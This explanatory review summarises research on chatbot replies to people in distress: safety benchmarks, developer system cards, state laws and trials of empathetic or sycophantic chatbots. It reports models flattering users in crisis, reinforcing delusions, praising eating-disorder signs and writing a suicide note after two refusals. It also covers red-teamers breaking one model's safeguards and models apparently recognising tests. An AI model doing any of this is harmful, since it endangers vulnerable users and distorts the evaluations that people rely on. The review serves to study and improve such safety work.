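The mPACT results also depended on how openly the user expressed the risk. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well with obvious signs of suicide risk but less well with early, subtle ones. All six models did worse on eating disorders than on suicide, partly because people often describe disordered eating as dieting or discipline. In one conversation, a user casually mentioned a clear sign of an eating disorder, and the model praised it as a "smart mom move".

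The largest study of such cases comes from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models, released from May 2024 to July 2026, and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support more often than older ones. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so these rates don't apply to everyday use.

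Most of the remaining problems arose when users' distress appeared within a request for practical or creative help. Newer models still helped write stories about suicide when details suggested that the story was about the user, and they occasionally helped with farewell notes. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that helpful and harmful behavior increasingly appear in the same reply, such as when a model urges the user to seek support and then completes the task. Such a reply is still unsafe even if it includes a hotline number.

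Chatbots can't treat every ambiguous message as an emergency, and human experts disagree about which messages signal a crisis. In Arnaiz-Rodriguez's data, when one expert labeled a message as an anxiety crisis, another labeled it as no crisis about half the time. A nurse, a novelist and a person at risk might all ask the same question about a medicine. Asking why the user wants to know, or whether they are safe, is the first step of the gatekeeper method and would often help to tell these users apart, but some chatbots rarely ask questions.

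### Do replies get worse in long conversations?

Chatbots' replies may get worse as a conversation gets longer, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on indirect signals. In DistressBench, chatbots scored an average of 68.5% in conversations with several user messages and 74.2% in those with one. The longer conversations may have been harder, or their rubrics may have required more. Rein and colleagues tried to measure any decline directly by having clinicians rate the safety of each reply in turn, but they discarded the ratings because the clinicians' agreement was close to chance (a kappa of about 0.03).

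They also published 20 much longer conversations, of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to lead Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite into unsafe behavior. The testers succeeded in 18. The most common fault, in 15 conversations, was flattering or agreeing with the user during a crisis. The model encouraged emotional dependency in 10 conversations and reinforced delusions in 10. These results show that sustained pressure can break down one small model's safeguards, but not how often this happens with ordinary users or at what point in a conversation it begins.

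The mPACT role plays lasted longer than most of those in DistressBench. Danielle Schlosser, a psychologist who co-founded mpathic, told Axios that the quality of advice tends to fall in long conversations, but mpathic's announcement includes no figures on this. OpenAI now trains ChatGPT to notice warning signs that emerge over time, but a three-message test can't measure how well that works.

### A warm reply and what it left undone

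Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in the months before her death, she used a prompt from Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry. Her human therapist didn't know she was suicidal. Her family learned of the conversations months after she died.

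When Laura Reiley's daughter told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, it praised her for being "brave" and said that having them did not define her capacity to heal. It then gave her a six-step plan that included seeing a therapist, listing her triggers and emergency contacts, and calling 988. The reply was kind, recognized the risk and named a crisis line, so it would have met several of DistressBench's criteria. Nobody knows whether she called, and Reiley thinks the long list of bullet points was easy to ignore.

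Reiley says the chatbot never assessed how likely her daughter, Rottenberg, was to act on her suicidal thoughts. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log, said it responded to Rottenberg's requests rather than to her state of mind. Whiteside would have first asked about the suicidal thoughts, including what they had been like that day and what had happened just before they began. The chatbot twice refused to write a suicide note, then wrote one when Rottenberg asked a third time.

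Reiley believes that without the chatbot her daughter might have confided in someone and might still be alive. A single case can't establish that, and the model predates the improvements Transluce measured. But the log shows a limit of general advice, because ChatGPT told Rottenberg to talk to a therapist when she already had one and was hiding her suicidal thoughts from them. Whiteside thinks ChatGPT should have explored why she didn't want to tell her therapist and helped her find a way to do it.

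## What do developers ask of their models, and how do they test it?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish rules for their chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic ask for replies that are kind, honest and unlikely to make users dependent. OpenAI's tests are narrower and mostly check whether a reply breaks its safety rules. OpenAI has reported large gains on these tests since October 2025, as well as at least two setbacks. Outsiders can check only some of the results.

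### What the companies' documents ask for

OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, Anthropic in its constitution for Claude, and Google in its policy guidelines for the Gemini app.

In the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to be sycophantic, and Anthropic also rejects flattery. Anthropic holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than most people keep, which rules out even white lies. It wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude may choose what to emphasize, so it could begin with the hurt of the woman who wrote about the birthday, but it shouldn't assure her that her sister cares when it has no way of knowing.

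Anthropic and OpenAI both allow their models to give emotional support. Anthropic accepts that some people will rely on Claude for it, and wants Claude to show that it cares about them having other sources of support. OpenAI wants its models to respect users' real-world relationships and not to encourage exclusive or dependent ones. It also rules out romantic roleplay with users under 18.

The companies differ more in how they handle risk. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes training ChatGPT to acknowledge the feelings of someone who wants to hurt themselves and direct them to a crisis line, such as 988 in the US or Samaritans in the UK. In October 2025, OpenAI also made the Model Spec more explicit about indirect signs of suicide risk and about not affirming beliefs that may be delusions. Anthropic lets users ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when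 they talk about personal struggles, if there are no signs of risk. When a life is in danger, Claude should always point to emergency services, even when another company's product restricts what it can discuss. Google's guidelines are mostly a list of outputs to avoid, such as instructions for suicide or self-harm, and have much less about what a supportive reply should contain.

Developers can also act outside the chat. In August 2025, OpenAI said that staff review conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others, and may contact the police if the threat is imminent. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy, so a lot depended on how the chatbot replied to a suicidal user.

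### The October 2025 update

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, with help from the more than 170 clinicians mentioned earlier. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its guidelines became 65% to 80% less common than with the August version. It didn't give the starting rate, so a 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% of replies in sensitive conversations to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

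OpenAI measured the change in three ways. I calculated the second row of the table from the first.

| Measure | Psychosis, mania and delusions | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies in automated tests, before and after | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
| Fall in undesired replies, automated tests | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Fall in undesired replies, estimated from real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
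| Fall in undesired replies, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The clinicians found the smallest improvement in every column, even though they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o rather than the August version of GPT-5. That should have made the improvement look larger, at least for mental health emergencies, where OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o. The clinicians may have found less improvement because they judged different conversations, or because OpenAI trained the model on the same guidelines that the automated graders apply, while clinicians also use their own standards. Platformer took the clinicians' figures as a sign that OpenAI still had work to do.

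OpenAI also published a sample reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. It acknowledges that the user is scared without endorsing the belief, and says plainly that no outside force can steal or insert thoughts. The reply then suggests slow breathing and other calming steps, lists people to contact, mentions 988 and asks what feels most frightening. It covers most of what clinicians expect, but is more than 300 words long.

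### What the asterisks mean

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives more detailed scores. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Each score is the share of replies in which an LLM judge found nothing that broke OpenAI's policies.

| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 0.273* | 0.926 |
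| Emotional reliance | 0.507* | 0.976 |
| Self-harm: intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm: instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |

The asterisks mark tests that OpenAI wrote after it launched the August version, so it released that model without knowing its scores on them. The two largest improvements are on these tests.

OpenAI's choice of test cases probably exaggerates those improvements, because it built all four tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. Suppose a developer collects 100 conversations, 70 of them because the current model failed on them. A different model that is no safer overall will probably fail on somewhat different conversations, so it will do better on these 100. This effect may explain some of the rise from 0.273 to 0.926, although selection alone is unlikely to explain a gain that large.

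In its system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI describes the test cases as close to a "worst case". They are typically very long conversations in which an earlier model has already behaved badly, and the new model has to recover. The 0.273 therefore does not mean that ChatGPT mishandled almost three-quarters of its conversations with people who showed signs of psychosis. Estimates from real use avoid this problem, but the relevant conversations are so rare that small changes in how OpenAI detects them can substantially change the result.

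OpenAI's two publications also give different self-harm figures. The announcement's rise from 77% to 91% matches neither self-harm row in the system card, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

The judge checks only for disallowed content, so an unhelpful reply can pass these tests. DistressBench also gives credit for useful steps.

The October version's accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, also fell slightly, from 46% to 44%. A drop is consistent with the warmth training experiment, but this one is too small, and the update changed too much else, to attribute it to a more supportive tone.

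### Risk that builds up over time

A user may reveal a risk gradually. Suppose the birthday writer says on Monday that nobody would notice if she were gone. On Thursday, she opens a new chat and asks for help writing notes to go with some belongings she is giving away. Thursday's request looks harmless unless the chatbot knows what she said on Monday.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, then give an unsafe answer many messages later. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes two changes meant to address this. OpenAI trained the model to interpret a request in light of earlier warning signs and introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that record those signs for use in later conversations.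 A separate model writes the notes, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Improvement across conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

These figures show how much the rate of safe responses improved, but OpenAI did not publish the rates themselves. If "improved by 50%" means that the rate rose by half, it was at most two-thirds before the update, since it can't exceed 100% afterwards. ChatGPT must then have failed at least a third of the long suicide and self-harm cases before the update. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, ChatGPT must have failed at least half.

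In October 2025, however, OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability on another set of difficult long conversations. The new cases were presumably much harder, so such scores depend heavily on which conversations a developer selects.

OpenAI also scored the summaries, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. An inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT treat an ordinary request as a warning sign. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. The update covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance or delusions.

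### What the latest system cards report

OpenAI now also tests its models on simulated users who react to what the chatbot says. The simulations cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and a judge checks every reply instead of only the last one. Progress on OpenAI's tests has been uneven:

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Better than GPT-5.1, which had scored lower on fixed tests of all three areas |
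| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | Significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant on simulated self-harm conversations, similar on the other two |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three simulations |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (September 2026) | No significant difference from their GPT-5.6 counterparts |

The August result is the most informative. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the company released the model despite the worse self-harm score, because a trial with real users had not shown an increase in undesired replies. The decision may have been reasonable, since the simulated users are deliberately difficult. But serious self-harm conversations are rare, so a trial would need very many users to detect a modest increase. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring the model and investigate why the two results differed.

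OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra also did better when a risk was only implied and became clear over the whole conversation. Several independent tests found this kind of case the hardest for chatbots. Astra's gain on simulated self-harm conversations may be partly a recovery, if OpenAI compared Astra with the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The simulation score is the share of individual replies that follow OpenAI's policies, so it can make whole conversations sound safer than they are. If 99% of replies are acceptable and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 replies has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of having no failures. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so more than 82% of conversations would be free of them.

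OpenAI's system card for Astra has no section on sycophancy. Its deception tests cover other behavior, such as falsely claiming to have completed a coding task. The original GPT-5 system card did include a sycophancy test. Its absence from Astra's card matters because Astra sometimes gave in to pressure to agree when Pulipaka and colleagues tested it.

Anthropic has published similar tests of its late-2025 models. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 78%, compared with 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. Anthropic then had the models take over real conversations that older versions of Claude had begun. The scores fell to 70% for Opus 4.5, 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for Opus 4.1. As in OpenAI's worst-case tests, the models had to correct a conversation that might already have gone wrong. These scores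 aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because each company wrote its own cases and decided for itself what counted as appropriate.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check more about how models respond to people in distress than they could in 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, an open benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). OpenAI argues that earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and left out ordinary situations, such as a difficult relationship or everyday stress, where much emotional support takes place. It has since added the benchmark to its system cards, starting with *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) separates out the mental health conversations in OpenAI's older, publicly available health benchmark, whose overall score could hide poor results on them.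 Anthropic has released Petri, an open-source tool for testing models for sycophancy and other faults.

Once a benchmark is published, developers can train their models to do well on it. Private tests avoid this problem, but outsiders can't check the results. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the tests behind the October 2025 scores, which draw on users' conversations, or verify its estimates from real use.

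Transluce's independent evaluation addressed part of this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymized information about how people use their chatbots for mental health support, which helped make its simulated users more realistic. Both companies and Google DeepMind also gave it special access to compare their consumer apps with the API, the interface for software developers that most outside researchers use for testing. The apps showed banners with crisis resources but were otherwise not generally safer than the API. Tests through the API may therefore be a reasonable guide to what people see in the apps, at least for current models. Older models such as GPT-4o are no longer in the apps, so Transluce could test them only through the API.

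Transluce published its transcripts, judges' results and rubrics, along with a template of its agreements with the three companies. Others can therefore dispute its scoring, but they would need the companies' permission to repeat the comparison with the apps.

Independent testers may also reach a very different conclusion from the developer's. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra outscored GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas of its tests for users under 18, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. A month later, the nonprofit Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Both findings could be right, since a model can improve on its predecessor and still fall short of a child safety group's standards.

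Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. On a set of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed signs of recognizing a test in 8.83% of runs, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The rate may differ in conversations about distress, but a simulated user who behaves oddly could reveal the test there too. If the model then behaved better, its scores would overstate how safely it treats real people.

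### What the law requires of a reply

Two US states require certain chatbots to have a crisis protocol. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, bans companies from offering one unless it makes "reasonable efforts" to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A companion that detects them must refer the user to a crisis service such as 988. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires a protocol to prevent "companion chatbots" from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and a referral to a hotline or text line if the user expresses such thoughts. Companies must publish details of the protocol on their websites. Both laws define the chatbots they cover partly by their ability to sustain a human-like relationship, so people may dispute how far the laws apply to general-purpose assistants.

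The laws require little of the reply itself, and neither requires empathy. A chatbot that detected the risk and displayed a crisis line's number would probably meet the referral requirement, even if it never asked whether the person was safe or tried to calm them. From July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, but not whether anyone used them.

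## What happens over weeks of empathetic conversation?

Over several weeks, a warmer or more agreeable chatbot makes people feel more understood, and a warmer one also makes them more attached to it. Researchers have not shown that either trait reduces loneliness or improves wellbeing. Talking to a chatbot about personal matters makes some people more willing to do so again. Most of these effects are small, and the trials that compared chatbots lasted only three to six weeks.

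### Why repetition matters

Suppose the woman who wrote the birthday message gets a kind reply and feels better, then writes to the chatbot every evening for a month. The conversations might help her decide what to say to her sister. The kind words might also lose their effect with repetition, leaving her no better off. Or she might stop calling the friends she used to confide in, and find her sister's clumsier replies harder to put up with. The first evening's reply could get the same empathy rating in all three cases.

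Comparing heavy users with light users can't settle which of these happens, because lonely people may use chatbots more. Random assignment solves that problem, but what the trial tests depends on what the comparison group does. If that group uses a similar chatbot with a plainer style, the trial tests the effect of empathy. If it plays a game or does nothing, the trial tests the effect of using a chatbot at all, including the daily routine and the time taken from other activities. Researchers also need to check on people after the last session, since relief may fade quickly, and to track who left early, since people who dislike a chatbot may stop using it.

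### A coach with less empathy

*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-week trial meant to vary only a chatbot's empathy. The researchers built three versions of a WhatsApp coach that used GPT-4o to encourage inactive people to exercise. The first was instructed not to be empathetic. The second expressed empathy in GPT-4o's usual way. The third also looked for cues such as self-criticism and responded to them as health professionals do. Participants switched to a different version each week.

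Thirty-three people started, but the main analysis covers only 13, mostly women in their twenties. The table shows their average ratings and self-reported steps. Self-efficacy here means confidence that they could follow the coach's advice.

| Measure | Non-empathetic | Standard | Empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per day | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |
| Intention to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
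| Self-efficacy (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.26 | 4.13 |
| Chatbot's sincerity | 4.55 | 4.93 | 5.04 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Sincerity was one of the trial's measures of trust. The empathetic version also scored higher on reliability but slightly lower on ethics.

The best evidence for empathy is that the average daily change in both intention and self-efficacy was about 0.01 points more positive with the empathetic version than with the non-empathetic one. The p-values were 0.031 and 0.047, which is weak evidence when researchers test this many outcomes. The empathetic version may also have only prevented a decline, rather than produced a gain. The paper reports that intention fell by 0.09 points a day, but that would take the average from above 4 to below 1 within six weeks. If the correct figure is 0.009, intention stayed roughly level with the empathetic version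 and fell slightly with the non-empathetic one.

The dropout figures are weak evidence of a difference between the versions. Li and colleagues report 50% for the non-empathetic version, 33% for the standard one and 17% for the empathetic one. These are shares of the 18 people who dropped out, grouped by the version they had used last, not dropout rates for each version. They correspond to about nine, six and three people. If people were equally likely to leave under any version, a split at least this uneven would still happen about a quarter of the time.

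Participants' daily steps rose by about 69 with each day of the study, whichever version of the chatbot they were using. They said the regular check-ins held them accountable, and one felt "pressured to do something" because the chatbot would ask again. If the check-ins caused the rise, that would be an effect of using the chatbot rather than of its empathy. But the trial had no group without a chatbot coach, so we can't tell from this trial whether the chatbot caused the rise.

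Many participants didn't notice that the coach's empathy changed. An LLM judge using EPITOME scored the non-empathetic version lower than the other two versions on all three mechanisms, but the scores for those two did not differ significantly. The trial is too small to show whether empathy helps people exercise, so it is more useful as an example of how to design a larger one.

### A friendlier chatbot for four weeks

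*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger trial of style. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The researchers added a vector to the model's internal activity, much as Anthropic did in its emotion experiments, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims personal experiences and acts as if it is invested in the user. This style is broader than expressed empathy, but includes phrases such as "That breaks my heart".

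The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal topics or UK politics, so the effects of style and topic can be separated. The table shows differences in points on 100-point scales, except in the last row.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding | Emotional topics compared with politics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | No significant difference |
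| Helpful | No significant difference | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on it between sessions | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No significant difference | −0.06 standard deviations |

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. Over the same weeks, people became sadder when conversations ended, especially in the final week, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking chatbots. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, and estimate that it affects one extra person for every 23 who get a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The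 pattern describes trends in people's ratings and is not a diagnosis of dependence.

People were most engaged with and attached to a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot, while the most extreme version put them off. The median model released in 2025 was slightly less relationship-seeking than that moderate version.

The friendlier style improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank over the month. It made no detectable difference to their emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or their social health (loneliness and social connection). People who discussed emotional topics ended with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Compared with people in a separate study who had only one conversation, at the start of the month, those who discussed politics improved and those who discussed emotional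 topics didn't change. Emotional conversations may therefore have failed to help rather than caused harm, but the researchers didn't assign people randomly to the two studies.

This is the strongest evidence on the effects of a chatbot's style over time. However, the main results compare friendly chatbots with deliberately cold ones, so the difference between a friendly chatbot and an ordinary one may be smaller.

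### A month with ChatGPT

Two papers report on a trial that researchers from OpenAI and MIT ran with 981 people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results, on loneliness and dependence. Shi and colleagues, whose experiments on choosing a listener appeared earlier, then analyzed whom the participants wanted to talk to afterwards.

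Participants used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive daily prompts on personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), receive daily prompts on non-personal topics (such as how historical events shaped technology), or talk about anything they liked. They also assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice.

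On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialized slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so holidays or the season could have caused both changes. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who could choose any topic, but slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Emotional dependence meant feeling they needed the chatbot and being upset when separated from it. If the published coefficients are in scale points, the differences were only 0.03 on a four-point loneliness scale and 0.06 on a five-point dependence scale.

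People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, socialized less and were more dependent on it at the end, even after adjustment for their starting scores. Longer use didn't necessarily cause these outcomes, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes, and those whose month was going badly may have talked more. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day.

Comparing the two voices is the trial's closest test of empathy, though they also differed in intonation and in what people discussed with them. An LLM classifier labeled 43% of the engaging voice's messages as empathetic, compared with 29% of the neutral voice's. The engaging voice did not leave people clearly lonelier or more dependent than the neutral voice did. Its users scored 0.03 points lower on loneliness and 0.11 points lower on dependence than text users, while the neutral voice's users scored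 0.04 and 0.07 points lower than text users.

Participants who thought the chatbot recognized their feelings and showed concern socialized more with people at the end of the trial, while those who thought it shared their emotions were more dependent on it. Fang and colleagues treat these links as ideas for future studies, because the trial didn't control how participants saw the chatbot.

### Whom people want to talk to next

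At the start and end of the month, participants said whether they would choose a chatbot, a human or both for venting or talking about personal issues.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
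| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

People assigned non-personal topics hardly changed their preferences, so using ChatGPT was not enough on its own to change them. People who could discuss anything shifted toward AI almost as much as the personal group did, although only about 10% of their conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group. A few such conversations may be enough, or people who chose their own topics may have been more impressed by the chatbot in general.

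The groups already differed before the trial began, by more than random assignment usually produces. Exclusions may partly explain this, since only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences and still found a larger shift toward AI in the personal and any-topic groups than in the non-personal group. The shift away from humans was significantly larger only in the personal group.

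Participants were more likely to choose AI at the end of the trial if their chatbot had expressed more empathy or validated their feelings more often. But participants who shared more problems were also more likely to choose AI, and sharing problems gives a chatbot more occasions to respond with empathy. The trial shows that the topic of conversation changed people's preferences, but it doesn't show whether empathetic wording did.

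Participants in the personal group became more willing to confide in AI but were less dependent on it than the any-topic group. Both can be true because someone can see a chatbot as a good place to vent without missing it when it's unavailable.

In Studies 2 and 3 by Shi and colleagues, people had a single five-minute conversation with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of the AI group said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of the human group. Before the conversation, about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had chosen an AI, according to the sample breakdown. The share choosing an AI therefore rose by only about 2 percentage points in the AI group and fell by about 17 in the human group, although the paper presents the result as evidence that talking to AI draws people toward it.

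So most of the gap came from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to talk to another. They had found the stranger 1.23 points less judgmental than they expected, on a seven-point scale. This result is more hopeful than the paper's framing suggests, because fear of judgment was a major reason for choosing AI, and five minutes with a person reduced it. Still, among people who had originally wanted a human, those who talked to an AI were more likely to choose AI next time than those who talked to a human.

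All these preferences are self-reported. Neither the trial nor the experiments recorded whom people actually turned to later.

### When the chatbot takes the user's side

A chatbot that agrees with everything may affect how people see their friends and family. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in five studies with 3,075 people. They compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which affirmed users' views, with a neutral version that presented several perspectives. Both had the same instructions about tone.

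In one study, 592 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two versions, then imagined discussing it with someone they were close to. Those who used the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26).

The longest study had 1,364 participants and lasted three weeks, with 12 conversations for those who used a chatbot. Over that time, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social interactions than those who talked to a neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The sycophantic group also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, with a gap of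 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction, which fits the idea that easy understanding from a chatbot makes people seem worse by comparison.

The paper's title combines two separate results. The researchers measured expected effort after one conversation and satisfaction over three weeks, so they didn't show that human contact felt increasingly effortful. People in a fourth group, who used no chatbot, didn't complete the weekly surveys, so the researchers can't tell whether the sycophantic version made people less satisfied or the neutral version made them more satisfied. They also chose topics in which the user was considering or had already done something unwise, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary conversations.

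It is also unclear how much of the effect came from endorsement. To create the neutral version, the researchers used a second model call to remove any remaining "validating or affirming language". This may have removed ordinary comfort as well as agreement, and people in another of the studies rated the sycophantic version as more emotionally supportive. Part of the effect could therefore come from comfort that an honest chatbot would also offer.

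In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral version did. This suggests that part of the large effect Cheng and colleagues found in their earlier research on conflicts may have come from the critical chatbots they used for comparison, though the two teams used different measures.

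Many people prefer the sycophantic version even after trying others. In the last study, 500 people had short conversations with sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, without being told which was which. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked which one they most wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. These people tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose a chatbot's personality may therefore do little to reduce sycophancy.

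### Using a chatbot or doing something else

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The trial could easily have missed a small effect, since it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more.

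The Replika users did report a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. This could mean that the chatbot encouraged them to seek out other people or that it left them wanting more than it provided. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike thought it had affected their relationships more, usually for the better. But seeing it as humanlike wasn't linked to their scores on a separate measure of social health, so they may have credited the chatbot with benefits it didn't bring.

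Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had continued with the app, compared with 62% of the word-game players. Most people assigned to a companion chatbot therefore didn't form a lasting habit. People who seek one out may be more likely to keep using it, but Guingrich and Graziano's trial can't show whether they are.

Researchers can also measure the effect of use by having people stop. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports that giving up AI made people less lonely, particularly people with older ChatGPT accounts. The effect didn't depend on how much time they usually spent with AI each day, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which more time chatting causes more loneliness. The result covers AI use in general, so it doesn't show that empathetic conversations caused the loneliness.

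The longest follow-up, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), surveyed people who already used Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters. It links sustained companionship with AI to lower wellbeing about a year later, through reduced contact with people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and the researchers corrected statistically for the missing ones. Participants chose for themselves whether to use a companion, so people who were already withdrawing from others may have been the ones who kept talking to it.

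## How do empathy scores compare with evaluations of mental health tools?

A high empathy score is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe or that it reduces symptoms. When clinicians rated support and safety in the same conversations, chatbots nearly always sounded supportive, even when they handled suicide risk badly. Some trials have found that people with access to a purpose-built chatbot do better than people on a waiting list, but they don't show whether empathy was the reason.

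### Four questions that empathy ratings leave open

Suppose the woman who wrote the birthday message has been depressed for months, and a clinic is considering offering her a chatbot while she waits for a therapist. The clinic needs to know whether people like her become less depressed when they use it, whether the chatbot would detect signs that she had become suicidal, and whether anyone would record the harm if a reply made her worse. It also needs to know whether the research behind these answers is sound. Depression often eases without treatment, for example, so a fall in symptoms is weak evidence that the chatbot helped unless the study had a comparison group.

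Researchers have more often measured what people think of a tool than whether it works. *A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support* covers 132 studies, but only 36 involved human clients. Of those 36 studies, 23 measured user experience, 12 measured clinical outcomes, and 26 had no control group. In *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care*, an expert group warns against confusing "conversational competence and clinical efficacy", because a model that talks like a person may not help a patient.

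### Therabot and the waiting list

Therabot is a text chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to deliver cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change the habits that go with them. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, who were randomly assigned to Therabot or a waiting list. Therabot users received daily prompts for four weeks and kept access without prompts for four more. On average, they sent 260 messages and spent about six hours using it.

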